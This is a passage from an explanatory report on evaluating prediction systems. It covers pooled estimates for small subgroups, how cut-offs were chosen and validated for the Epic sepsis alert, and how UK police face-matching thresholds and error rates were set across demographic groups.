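I don't read the paper as a case against reporting slices, and it recommends its method as a supplement. The objection doesn't undermine the finding about drains, because the causal explanation is simple. Doctors insert a drain after making the diagnosis, so a program meant to help them diagnose has to work on patients who don't have a drain.

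### Steadier estimates for small slices

Dividing patients by drain, sex and age at once soon leaves slices with a few dozen cases or fewer. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to drop such groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide exactly the patients they were looking for. Statisticians have an alternative called partial pooling, which moves each slice's result towards the overall result, and moves small slices the most. In its simplest form,

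estimate = B × (slice's own rate) + (1 − B) × (overall rate), with B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance of the true rates across slices and s² is the variance that chance alone would produce in a slice of that size.

Suppose a program's overall sensitivity is 90%, and true sensitivities typically differ between slices by about five percentage points. In a slice of 25 patients, the program catches 18, or 72%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of six points in a slice that size, so B is about 0.41 and the estimate is about 83%. With 400 patients and the same 72%, B would be about 0.92 and the estimate about 73.5%. The method moves the smaller slice's estimate further toward the overall 90% because a bad result in a small slice is, on average, partly due to chance.

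Newer versions also use what groups have in common. The structured regression paper fits a model of performance across related groups, and its estimates are considerably more accurate than those calculated separately for each group, including for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) extends the idea to several evaluations at once.

Pooling can understate the failures that assurance should reveal. If the program in the example caught none of the 25 patients, the formula would still estimate its sensitivity at 53%, although by the 3/n rule the true figure is probably no higher than about 12%. A better model would re-estimate the variation between slices after such a result and pull the estimate less strongly toward the average, but with few slices it has little information for doing so. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, found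 that standard pooling gave efficient but overconfident estimates in simulations. It favors a method that adjusts how much each group borrows from the others, which gives up some precision for more realistic margins of error.

How much to pool is still an open question. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking on held-out data whether the pooled estimates are more accurate than the raw ones. Evaluators should also print the raw count for every slice next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see a result such as "0 of 25" even if pooling makes it look better.

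## A hospital sepsis alert and the choice of its cut-off

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids work best when they start early, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that scans every patient's record and warns staff when sepsis looks likely.

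The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used sepsis prediction programs. Epic Systems includes it in its electronic health records software. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version as a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of facts from a patient's record and converts it into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater risk of developing sepsis. The software recalculates the score every 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches the hospital's cut-off. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8, and an operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

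### What a cut-off of 6 did at Michigan

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the cut-off of 6, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%. Only 12% of alerts were right (the positive predictive value). The counts below are per 1,000 stays and are rounded.

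| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 |

Doctors had already spotted many of the 22. Only about 5 of them had not received antibiotics in time, and those are the patients the 181 alerts might have helped. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves about 18 patients per 1,000 stays who were treated late and had no alert.

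These figures count each patient once, but the score keeps changing and can pass the cut-off many times. If staff reassessed a patient every time, they would assess 109 patients to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours. This workload, called the alert burden, affects safety as well as cost because people who see mostly false alerts start to ignore them.

### Deriving a cut-off from the cost of errors

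Whether 159 false alerts are too many for 22 caught cases depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a patient's chance of developing sepsis is p. An alert is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, and a false positive costs C_FP. If no alert goes out, the hospital misses a case with probability p, and a false negative costs C_FN. An alert is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

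Solving for p gives the cut-off with the lowest expected cost:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alert, p* is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is 5 times as bad, p* is 1/6, or 16.7%. The sepsis rate does not appear in the formula, because it is already part of each patient's p.

The table applies these ratios to the Michigan counts. It gives the total cost per 1,000 stays, in units of one false alert, for the cut-off of 6 and for two policies that need no software. It assumes that every correct alert prevents the whole cost of a missed case.

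| Policy | Missed case = 20 false alerts | Missed case = 5 false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at a score of 6 | 1,048 | 382 |
| Never alert | 1,327 | 332 |
| Check every patient | 934 | 934 |

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alert, checking every patient is better than using the alert, because 5.4% of the patients without an alert developed sepsis, which is above the formula's 4.8% threshold for an alert. The hospital would do better with no alerts if a missed case is only 5 times as bad. A cut-off of 6 is better than both checking everyone and having no alerts only if a missed case is between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alert.

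The table's assumption is generous to the alert. If an alert helps only patients who would otherwise have received antibiotics late, there were about 37 unhelpful alerts for each helpful one. The cut-off is then justified only if preventing one delay outweighs the burden of about 37 unhelpful alerts.

### Why the score has to be calibrated

The formula gives a probability, but the hospital has to enter a score. The two are interchangeable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of patients given a risk of 10% develop sepsis, and likewise for other values. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but it would make a calibrated model understate every patient's risk by half.

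The Michigan researchers found that the first version was poorly calibrated, so its scores could not be read as percentage risks. Epic made that misreading easy by saying, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the model indicates "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". If the scores were percentages, the suggested cut-offs of 5 to 8 would mean treating a missed case as roughly 12 to 19 times as bad as a false alert, which a hospital could defend. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a score of 60 from the second version does not mean a 60% risk.

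A hospital can avoid this problem by using its own records. For each score, it finds the share of patients who developed sepsis after just reaching that score, and it sets the cut-off where this share reaches p*. The positive predictive value averages over everyone above the cut-off, including the obvious cases, so it will usually be higher than the risk of a patient who only just triggers an alert.

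### What a justification would contain, and what was published

A documented rationale for a sepsis alert's cut-off could be short. Suppose the alert goes to a rapid response nurse, and each false alert leads to a ten-minute visit. A committee decides, for reasons it records, that one late treatment is as bad as twelve wasted visits, so p* is 1/13, or 7.7%. In the past year's records, 7.7% of the patients whose score had just reached 11 developed sepsis before discharge, so the cut-off is 11. The document would also have to state which definition of sepsis the committee used and what period the prediction covers, because the chance of sepsis in the next four hours is far smaller than the chance during the whole stay. It should also estimate the workload. At ten minutes each, 159 false alerts per 1,000 stays take about 27 hours of nursing time. If the nurse can't keep up, each further false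 alert does more harm than the last, and the committee has to revise its ratio.

The published reasons fall well short of this. Kamran and colleagues report who chose Michigan's cut-off and that it lay within Epic's range, but not why the committee preferred 6 to 5 or 8. Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, did give a reason for choosing 5, an analysis of the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, but stated no explicit weights for missed cases and false alarms.

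Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes at length a statement in which Epic gave its reasoning. Epic told each health system to set its own cut-offs, balancing missed cases against false alerts "for each type of user". A low value suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one suits doctors and nurses on the ward. This advice is sound and agrees with the formula, since a false alert does more harm when it interrupts a busy doctor. But the statement does not explain why the suggested range ran from 5 to 8. Epic's customers can see documents about the model that the public cannot, so there may be a fuller rationale that outsiders cannot check.

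Epic also objected that the Michigan researchers had picked a low cut-off. The researchers had used the value at which their hospital's alerts fired, which was within the company's own range. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the cut-off, and a higher cut-off would have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%.

### The same cut-off in nine hospitals

Even a well-justified cut-off may not work at another hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers attribute this to sepsis being hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. They suggest that such models may be most useful in hospitals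 with less severe cases, although the tool is meant to protect the sickest patients.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. In the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. It was 0.72 in the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The pattern is less consistent among the hospitals in between. One with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of the sepsis rate from that of cancer or multiple illnesses.

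Patel and colleagues included the two Michigan studies and calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65. None of the eleven results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The pooled figure is too high for the hospital at 0.54 and too low for the two at 0.72.

An alert would mean different things in different hospitals even if the model ranked patients equally well in all of them. With Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, 21% of alerts would be correct in a hospital where 12% of patients have sepsis, but only 7% would be correct where 4% have it. Patel and colleagues found cut-offs of 5, 6 and 8 in use across the studies, a narrow range compared with these differences.

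### Predictions made before anyone had acted

A warning is most useful before doctors suspect sepsis, so Kamran and colleagues tested how the model performed in that period, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a certain moment, then moved that moment earlier. The signs they used that clinicians had begun to act were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (a test for infection in the blood) or lactate (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is).

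| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity at 6 | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The first version of the model uses antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and prescribes them can raise the score. This is the same problem as with the chest drains, except that the slice is defined by time instead of by patient.

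The model's reliance on doctors' suspicion explains only part of the drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Prediction is also harder earlier in a stay, when the record holds less information. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so the harder task could account for roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 drop.

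Using each patient's highest score may also help explain why the AUC was below 0.5. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5, so the first group could have had many more chances to reach a high score by chance. This does not make the alert more useful, because a hospital that used it would have faced the same false alerts.

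### Epic's reply on the definition of sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so every study applies a rule to the medical record. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a leader of the 2021 study, attributed the gap between his results and Epic's to how Epic identified cases and dated their onset. Epic used hospital billing codes, which vary between hospitals, to identify cases, and it dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used definitions close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh considers Epic's definition imprecise, though he said its analysis was not wrong.

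Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition". It said that Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that Epic has since adopted, did not exist when it developed the first model. That is a fair defence of the model's development, which used records from 2013 to 2015, because Sepsis-3 dates from 2016. But the definition was two years old when Epic released the model in 2018.

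The general point is right, and later evidence supports it. Dutta and colleagues scored the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, under three definitions of sepsis. The patients and scores were the same each time, but the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Rules about timing can matter even more. Kamran and colleagues found AUCs of 0.62 and 0.87 using the same definition with different time limits. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between those figures, so a looser limit could account for the whole gap. Both sets of figures may then be correct, but a hospital that wants earlier treatment would still have to rely on the figures from the stricter limit.

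### How hospitals set the newer version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. When Patel and colleagues published their review, Epic pointed out in a statement quoted by the journalist Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. But as of August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

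*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the new version, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained the model on their own patients. The new version beat the old one at every site and every cut-off, and its AUC was in line with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. The study compared the sites by the score at which the model would catch 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

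| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A cut-off of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. Retraining makes the model fit each hospital better, but it also makes scores hard to compare between hospitals, and a hospital may need to recalculate its cut-off after every retraining.

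The 60% leaves out some patients, as the last row of the table shows. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria within that hour without one. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%. No software could have given much warning of these cases, but a hospital that plans its care around the alert should know that they exist.

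Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. They used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, leaving each health system to choose its own value after local testing. Sensitivity was 62%, with six false alerts for every true one. It varied greatly with age:

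| Age | Sepsis cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 25 | Specificity at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model ranks patients most accurately within the young group, but it misses most of their sepsis because their scores are generally low and the single cut-off of 25 is too high for them. The 35% is based on only 54 cases, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Comparing AUCs would have suggested that the model had a problem only with older patients.

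The same study also scored each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after a patient's first. When the study simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alert suppressed a later correct one. Silencing alerts to reduce the alert burden can therefore undo much of the benefit of a carefully chosen cut-off.

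Dutta and colleagues tried several statistical rules for choosing a cut-off. The rule that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity gave 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Using this rule implies a judgement about how much worse a missed case is than a false alert, because it minimises expected harm only if a missed case is (1 − r)/r times as bad, where r is the sepsis rate. That ratio is 33 for all patients, whose sepsis rate is 2.9%, and 9 for emergency admissions, whose rate is 10%. A hospital that used this rule to set both cut-offs would be acting as if missing sepsis mattered less than a third as much in emergency admissions as in patients overall, though nobody would argue that it does.

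They also ran a decision curve analysis, which applies the cost formula across a range of values of p* and compares the model with alerting for everyone and for no one. The model was worth using only at low values, where false alerts are given little weight. At most half of the alerts were right, however high they set the cut-off. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed 60% as a reasonable target, but neither version comes close to that in these studies.

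The second version seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. In the four-site study, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate lowered the AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics. But their version of Sepsis-3 dates sepsis onset from those same events, so the test could hardly have shown a drop. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off instead, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

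None of these validations measured whether patients lived longer. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggests the alert improves outcomes. It compared patients at Prisma Health before and after the first version was introduced, and the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterward. Dutta and colleagues consider the study open to serious bias because it identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis record more mild cases. Without a better estimate of how many deaths or complications an alert prevents, a hospital has to set C_FN largely by judgment.

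## Police face matching in the UK and a threshold that was raised and lowered again

UK police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million custody photographs, taken when officers detained people. When police have an image of an unknown person from a crime, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can search these photographs for the same face. This is called retrospective facial recognition, as opposed to live facial recognition, which checks people as they walk past a camera. Forces run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

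The software, made by Cognitec, compares the submitted image (the probe) with the custody photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the best-scoring photographs, up to a maximum number, and leaves out any that score below the match threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence.

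The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full report of the test, uses two error rates. A search is "mated" if the person in the probe image also has a photograph in the database, and "non-mated" if not.

True positive identification rate (TPIR) = mated searches that return the right person ÷ all mated searches

False positive identification rate (FPIR) = non-mated searches that return anyone ÷ all non-mated searches

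TPIR is the sensitivity of a search, and FPIR is 100% minus its specificity. A false positive can make a suspect of somebody in the database who looks like the unknown person in the probe, but it does not directly affect the unknown person.

### What the test found at each threshold

The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used images of 401 people, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some police cadets. It mixed their photographs with about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women, and ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the mated searches, but the system also returned somebody in every non-mated search, so the useful results are those with a threshold.

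| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

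At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate was 2.7%, but the rate for Black people was 5.5%. That second figure is also an average, and it hides a large difference between Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%). An evaluator who reported results by ethnicity and by sex, but not by both together, would have missed the worst-affected group.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but it also lost true matches, more in some groups than in others. The software still found 97.9% of Asian people, compared with 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. The lowest figure was 83.0%, for Black men, who had hardly any false positives at 0.80. The group with the worst results therefore depends on both the threshold and the kind of error.

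The gap in false positives by ethnicity is too large to be chance and would remain significant after correction for multiple testing, although the smaller gap between men and women (3.8% against 1.5%) might not. The exact rates are less certain. The 60 Black women in the test account for roughly 590 non-mated searches, but errors cluster by person, because someone with a lookalike in the database tends to match that lookalike repeatedly. Judging by the published margin of error, those searches carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the true rate for Black women could be from about 5% to 15%.

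### Why the rates differ in real use

The test used equal numbers of images from each group in its database and a fairly balanced set of probes. Real searches are less balanced. The laboratory also gives arrest numbers for England and Wales, where White men make up 69% of arrests and Black women 1%. If probes followed that pattern, the overall FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 2.7% to about 0.6%, even though the software and the 9.9% rate for Black women would be unchanged. A force that reported only its overall rate would appear to have almost no problem.

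The mix of probes also affects who appears on the lists. If the mix matched arrest numbers and the threshold were 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match, nine times their share of the probes. White men would be 29%, less than half their share of the probes. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance of the lists more than bias in the algorithm does. A fairer algorithm would not correct an imbalance caused by that choice.

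The size of the database is a bigger obstacle to using the laboratory's figures. The real one has about 100 times as many photographs, so each probe has about 100 times as many chances to match a stranger. If q is the chance that one comparison between strangers scores above the threshold, and all comparisons are independent, then for N photographs

FPIR = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs would become about 19% with 19 million. At 0.80, it would rise from 2.7% to about 94%. These estimates are too high, because false matches cluster on people with common-looking faces, but the rate would almost certainly rise. A false positive rate measured on a small database is a poor guide to the rate on a large one at the same threshold.

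The rate would also grow more for some groups than for others. Most false matches are with people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe. If custody photographs have the same demographic mix as arrests, the real database contains around 190,000 images of Black women, about six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. The gap between groups could therefore be much narrower in real use than in the laboratory. Measuring it would require a test on the full database or on one with the same mix.

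The volunteers' photographs, including the selfies, were sharp and mostly well posed, whereas police often start from a frame of CCTV. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that a threshold may need adjusting accordingly.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

Officials had already seen signs of a problem in 2022, when Home Office tests after a software upgrade found more false positives for women than for men and differences between ethnic groups. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to establish what happened next.

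In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces, ordered a higher threshold. This cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the next month the council reversed the decision.

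| Decision | Reason on record | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | It "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender | The old and new values, and how much bias the council would accept |
| Lower it again | A "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" | How many of the lost leads were correct, and how the council weighed them against false ones |

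Both decisions had fair but limited reasons. Neither reason amounts to a documented rationale, because an outsider can't use it to work out why the threshold should have one value rather than another. A middle value is an obvious candidate. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the true match rate by 1.6 percentage points and removed more than nine in ten false positives. The published extracts do not show whether anyone considered a middle value.

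The drop from 56% to 14% is the central evidence for the reversal, and it supports two opposite conclusions. If the higher threshold performed as 0.90 did in the laboratory, finding 91.9% of true matches with no false positives, then everyone returned in the 14% of searches was the right person, and only about 15% of all searches were for somebody in the database. At the old threshold, about 41% of all searches would have returned only strangers. The council would have removed nearly 40 false leads for every correct one it lost. By the cost formula used earlier for the sepsis alert, lowering the threshold again would make sense only if losing a correct lead were nearly 40 times as bad as producing a false one.

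The other possibility is that blurred CCTV images score low even when they show the right person. In that case the higher threshold may have discarded thousands of good leads a month, and the forces were right to complain. Police could have tested which explanation was closer to the truth by checking a few hundred searches that returned a match only at the lower threshold and counting how many had led to the right person. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that they did. The council treated the fall in the number of "investigative leads" as a loss of effectiveness, although a lead that points to the wrong person does harm.

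The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use, but the *Summary* gives a true match rate of "over 99%" at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and exceeds 99.0% only at lower thresholds. Unless the figure comes from another analysis, police therefore use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is at least about 10%. The same document describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with a gap at the setting police use every day.

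The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did, and only a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Whether trained staff catch the wrong matches

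Officials reply that the software makes no decisions. The *Summary* describes search results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained user and an investigator must both check each possible match by eye and always look for corroboration before acting. The Home Office says these safeguards existed before the test, and police have since reissued their training and guidance.

If the human checks work well, a lower threshold mainly takes up more of operators' time, and it may find offenders whom a higher one would miss. But the laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the human checks, so its results don't measure how many false matches operators catch. Their task is also likely to be hard, because the wrong faces they see are the ones most similar to the probe.

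Because of the bias, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police use the system. The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

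These findings contradict the claim that staff always seek corroboration, but they don't show that the checks usually fail, because "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are not rates. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said police remained committed to using it responsibly.

Police documents from November 2025 record no reports of wrongful arrests after searches of the database. That is some reassurance, but it depends on forces noticing and recording such cases, and nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a wrong match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software, notes that the inspectors found police did not always log their use of the system. If no record links a suspect to a search, police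 may never trace a wrongful arrest to face matching. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members hold forces to account locally, attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design in its statement (APCC, 2025).

The data protection regulator found similar weaknesses. It audited a sample of forces and found that some complied with data protection rules better than others, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was lower for retrospective searches than for live facial recognition, and that the regulator asked forces to improve staff training and record keeping and to check their systems for accuracy and bias.

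Forces could easily test the official reply directly. They could give operators a mixture of true matches and the software's false matches, without saying which was which, and report how often operators accepted a false match for each group of faces. If operators rejected 95% of false matches in every group, a 9.9% rate for Black women would fall to about 0.5% after the check. If they rejected half, it would still be about 5%.

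### One false alert among half a million faces

London's Metropolitan Police piloted live facial recognition in Croydon, south London. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* quotes the force's announcement that cameras scanned almost half a million people and produced "just one false alert". One false alert per half a million people is an error rate of 0.0002%, which sounds much better than any rate in the laboratory's table.

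The two figures measure different things. A live system compares each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people, which is far shorter than a database of 19 million photographs. Almost everyone who walks past is not on the list, and each of them adds to the denominator. A member of the public who is stopped would more likely want to know what share of alerts are wrong, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of all alerts. By that measure, a single false alert gives a rate of 1% if there were 100 alerts and 10% if there were ten.

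More figures are available for a five-month trial in Western Australia, where police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces or every 14 arrests, depending on whether the alerts are compared with scans or arrests. A civil liberties group there disputes how police calculated their error rate.

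A single false alert also gives very little information about particular groups. If 1% of the faces in Croydon belonged to one group, that group contributed about 5,000 scans. Even with no false alerts among them, the 3/n rule allows a true rate of up to 0.06%, which is 300 times the average. The claim also leaves out the rate of missed people, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert. The Metropolitan Police had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch wrote, and said it would include information on the pilot in an annual report due around October 2026.

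Retrospective searches need the same care, because an FPIR is not the share of leads that are wrong. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80, and 100 of them are for people in the database. The table applies the laboratory's rates to these searches.

| Probes show | Searches returning the right person | Searches returning only strangers | Share of leads that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
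| White people | 99 | Fewer than 1 | 0.4% |
| The test's mix of people | 99 | 24 | 20% |
| Black women | 99 | 89 | 47% |

An FPIR of 9.9% can therefore mean that nearly half of all leads are wrong. The more often police search for people who are already in the database, the smaller that share is.

Published counts suggest that many leads come to nothing. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the inspectorate's figures in CaraComp. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the Scottish one covers a single force and includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images. Still, similar systems could easily produce both figures, since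 only the 2% is limited to leads that someone confirmed.

### Ratios between groups and the American tests

A ratio between groups also depends on its denominator, the error rate of the group that does best. Wilding and Boffey report that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women at certain settings, a ratio that comes from dividing 9.9% by 0.1%. The margin of error on the 0.1% is as large as the figure itself, as it would be if there had been a single false match among the White women. In that case, one more false match would have roughly halved the ratio, and one fewer would have made it infinite. The difference of almost ten percentage points is much more stable, and it is a better measure of how many people the errors affect.

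Results from the United States show much larger ratios. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, runs continuing tests of algorithms submitted by developers and compares false matches by sex, age and region of origin. According to CaraComp, which took the figure from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, the best-performing algorithm as of March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. The figure appears to come from NIST's tests.

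So high overall accuracy does not prevent large differences between groups. But the ratio compares the worst of many groups with the best, and it tends to grow as testers divide people into more groups. It also doesn't show the rates themselves. The women's rate would be about one in 28,000 if the men's were one in ten million, but 3.6% if the men's were one in 10,000, which would be far more serious.

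The British test found a different pattern by age. At a threshold of 0.80, its lowest false positive rate, 0.1%, was for people aged 42 to 76. That group includes both sexes and all ethnicities, so its average could hide a high rate among older Black women. Still, the contrast is a good reason to test the algorithm that police use, because results for another company's product, or for a newer version of the same one, may not apply.

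### The replacement algorithm and the government's plans

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same images as the old one (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (Idemia uses a different scale), it found the right person in every mated search and returned nobody in any non-mated search, so error rates did not differ between groups.

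Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, where the overall FPIR was 5%, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 to 76. At 7,727, where the overall TPIR was 95%, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women. The laboratory reports no significant difference in false positives by ethnicity at 2,010, though the old algorithm had large differences at a similar overall rate. This is good evidence that the new algorithm is better and not just set more cautiously.

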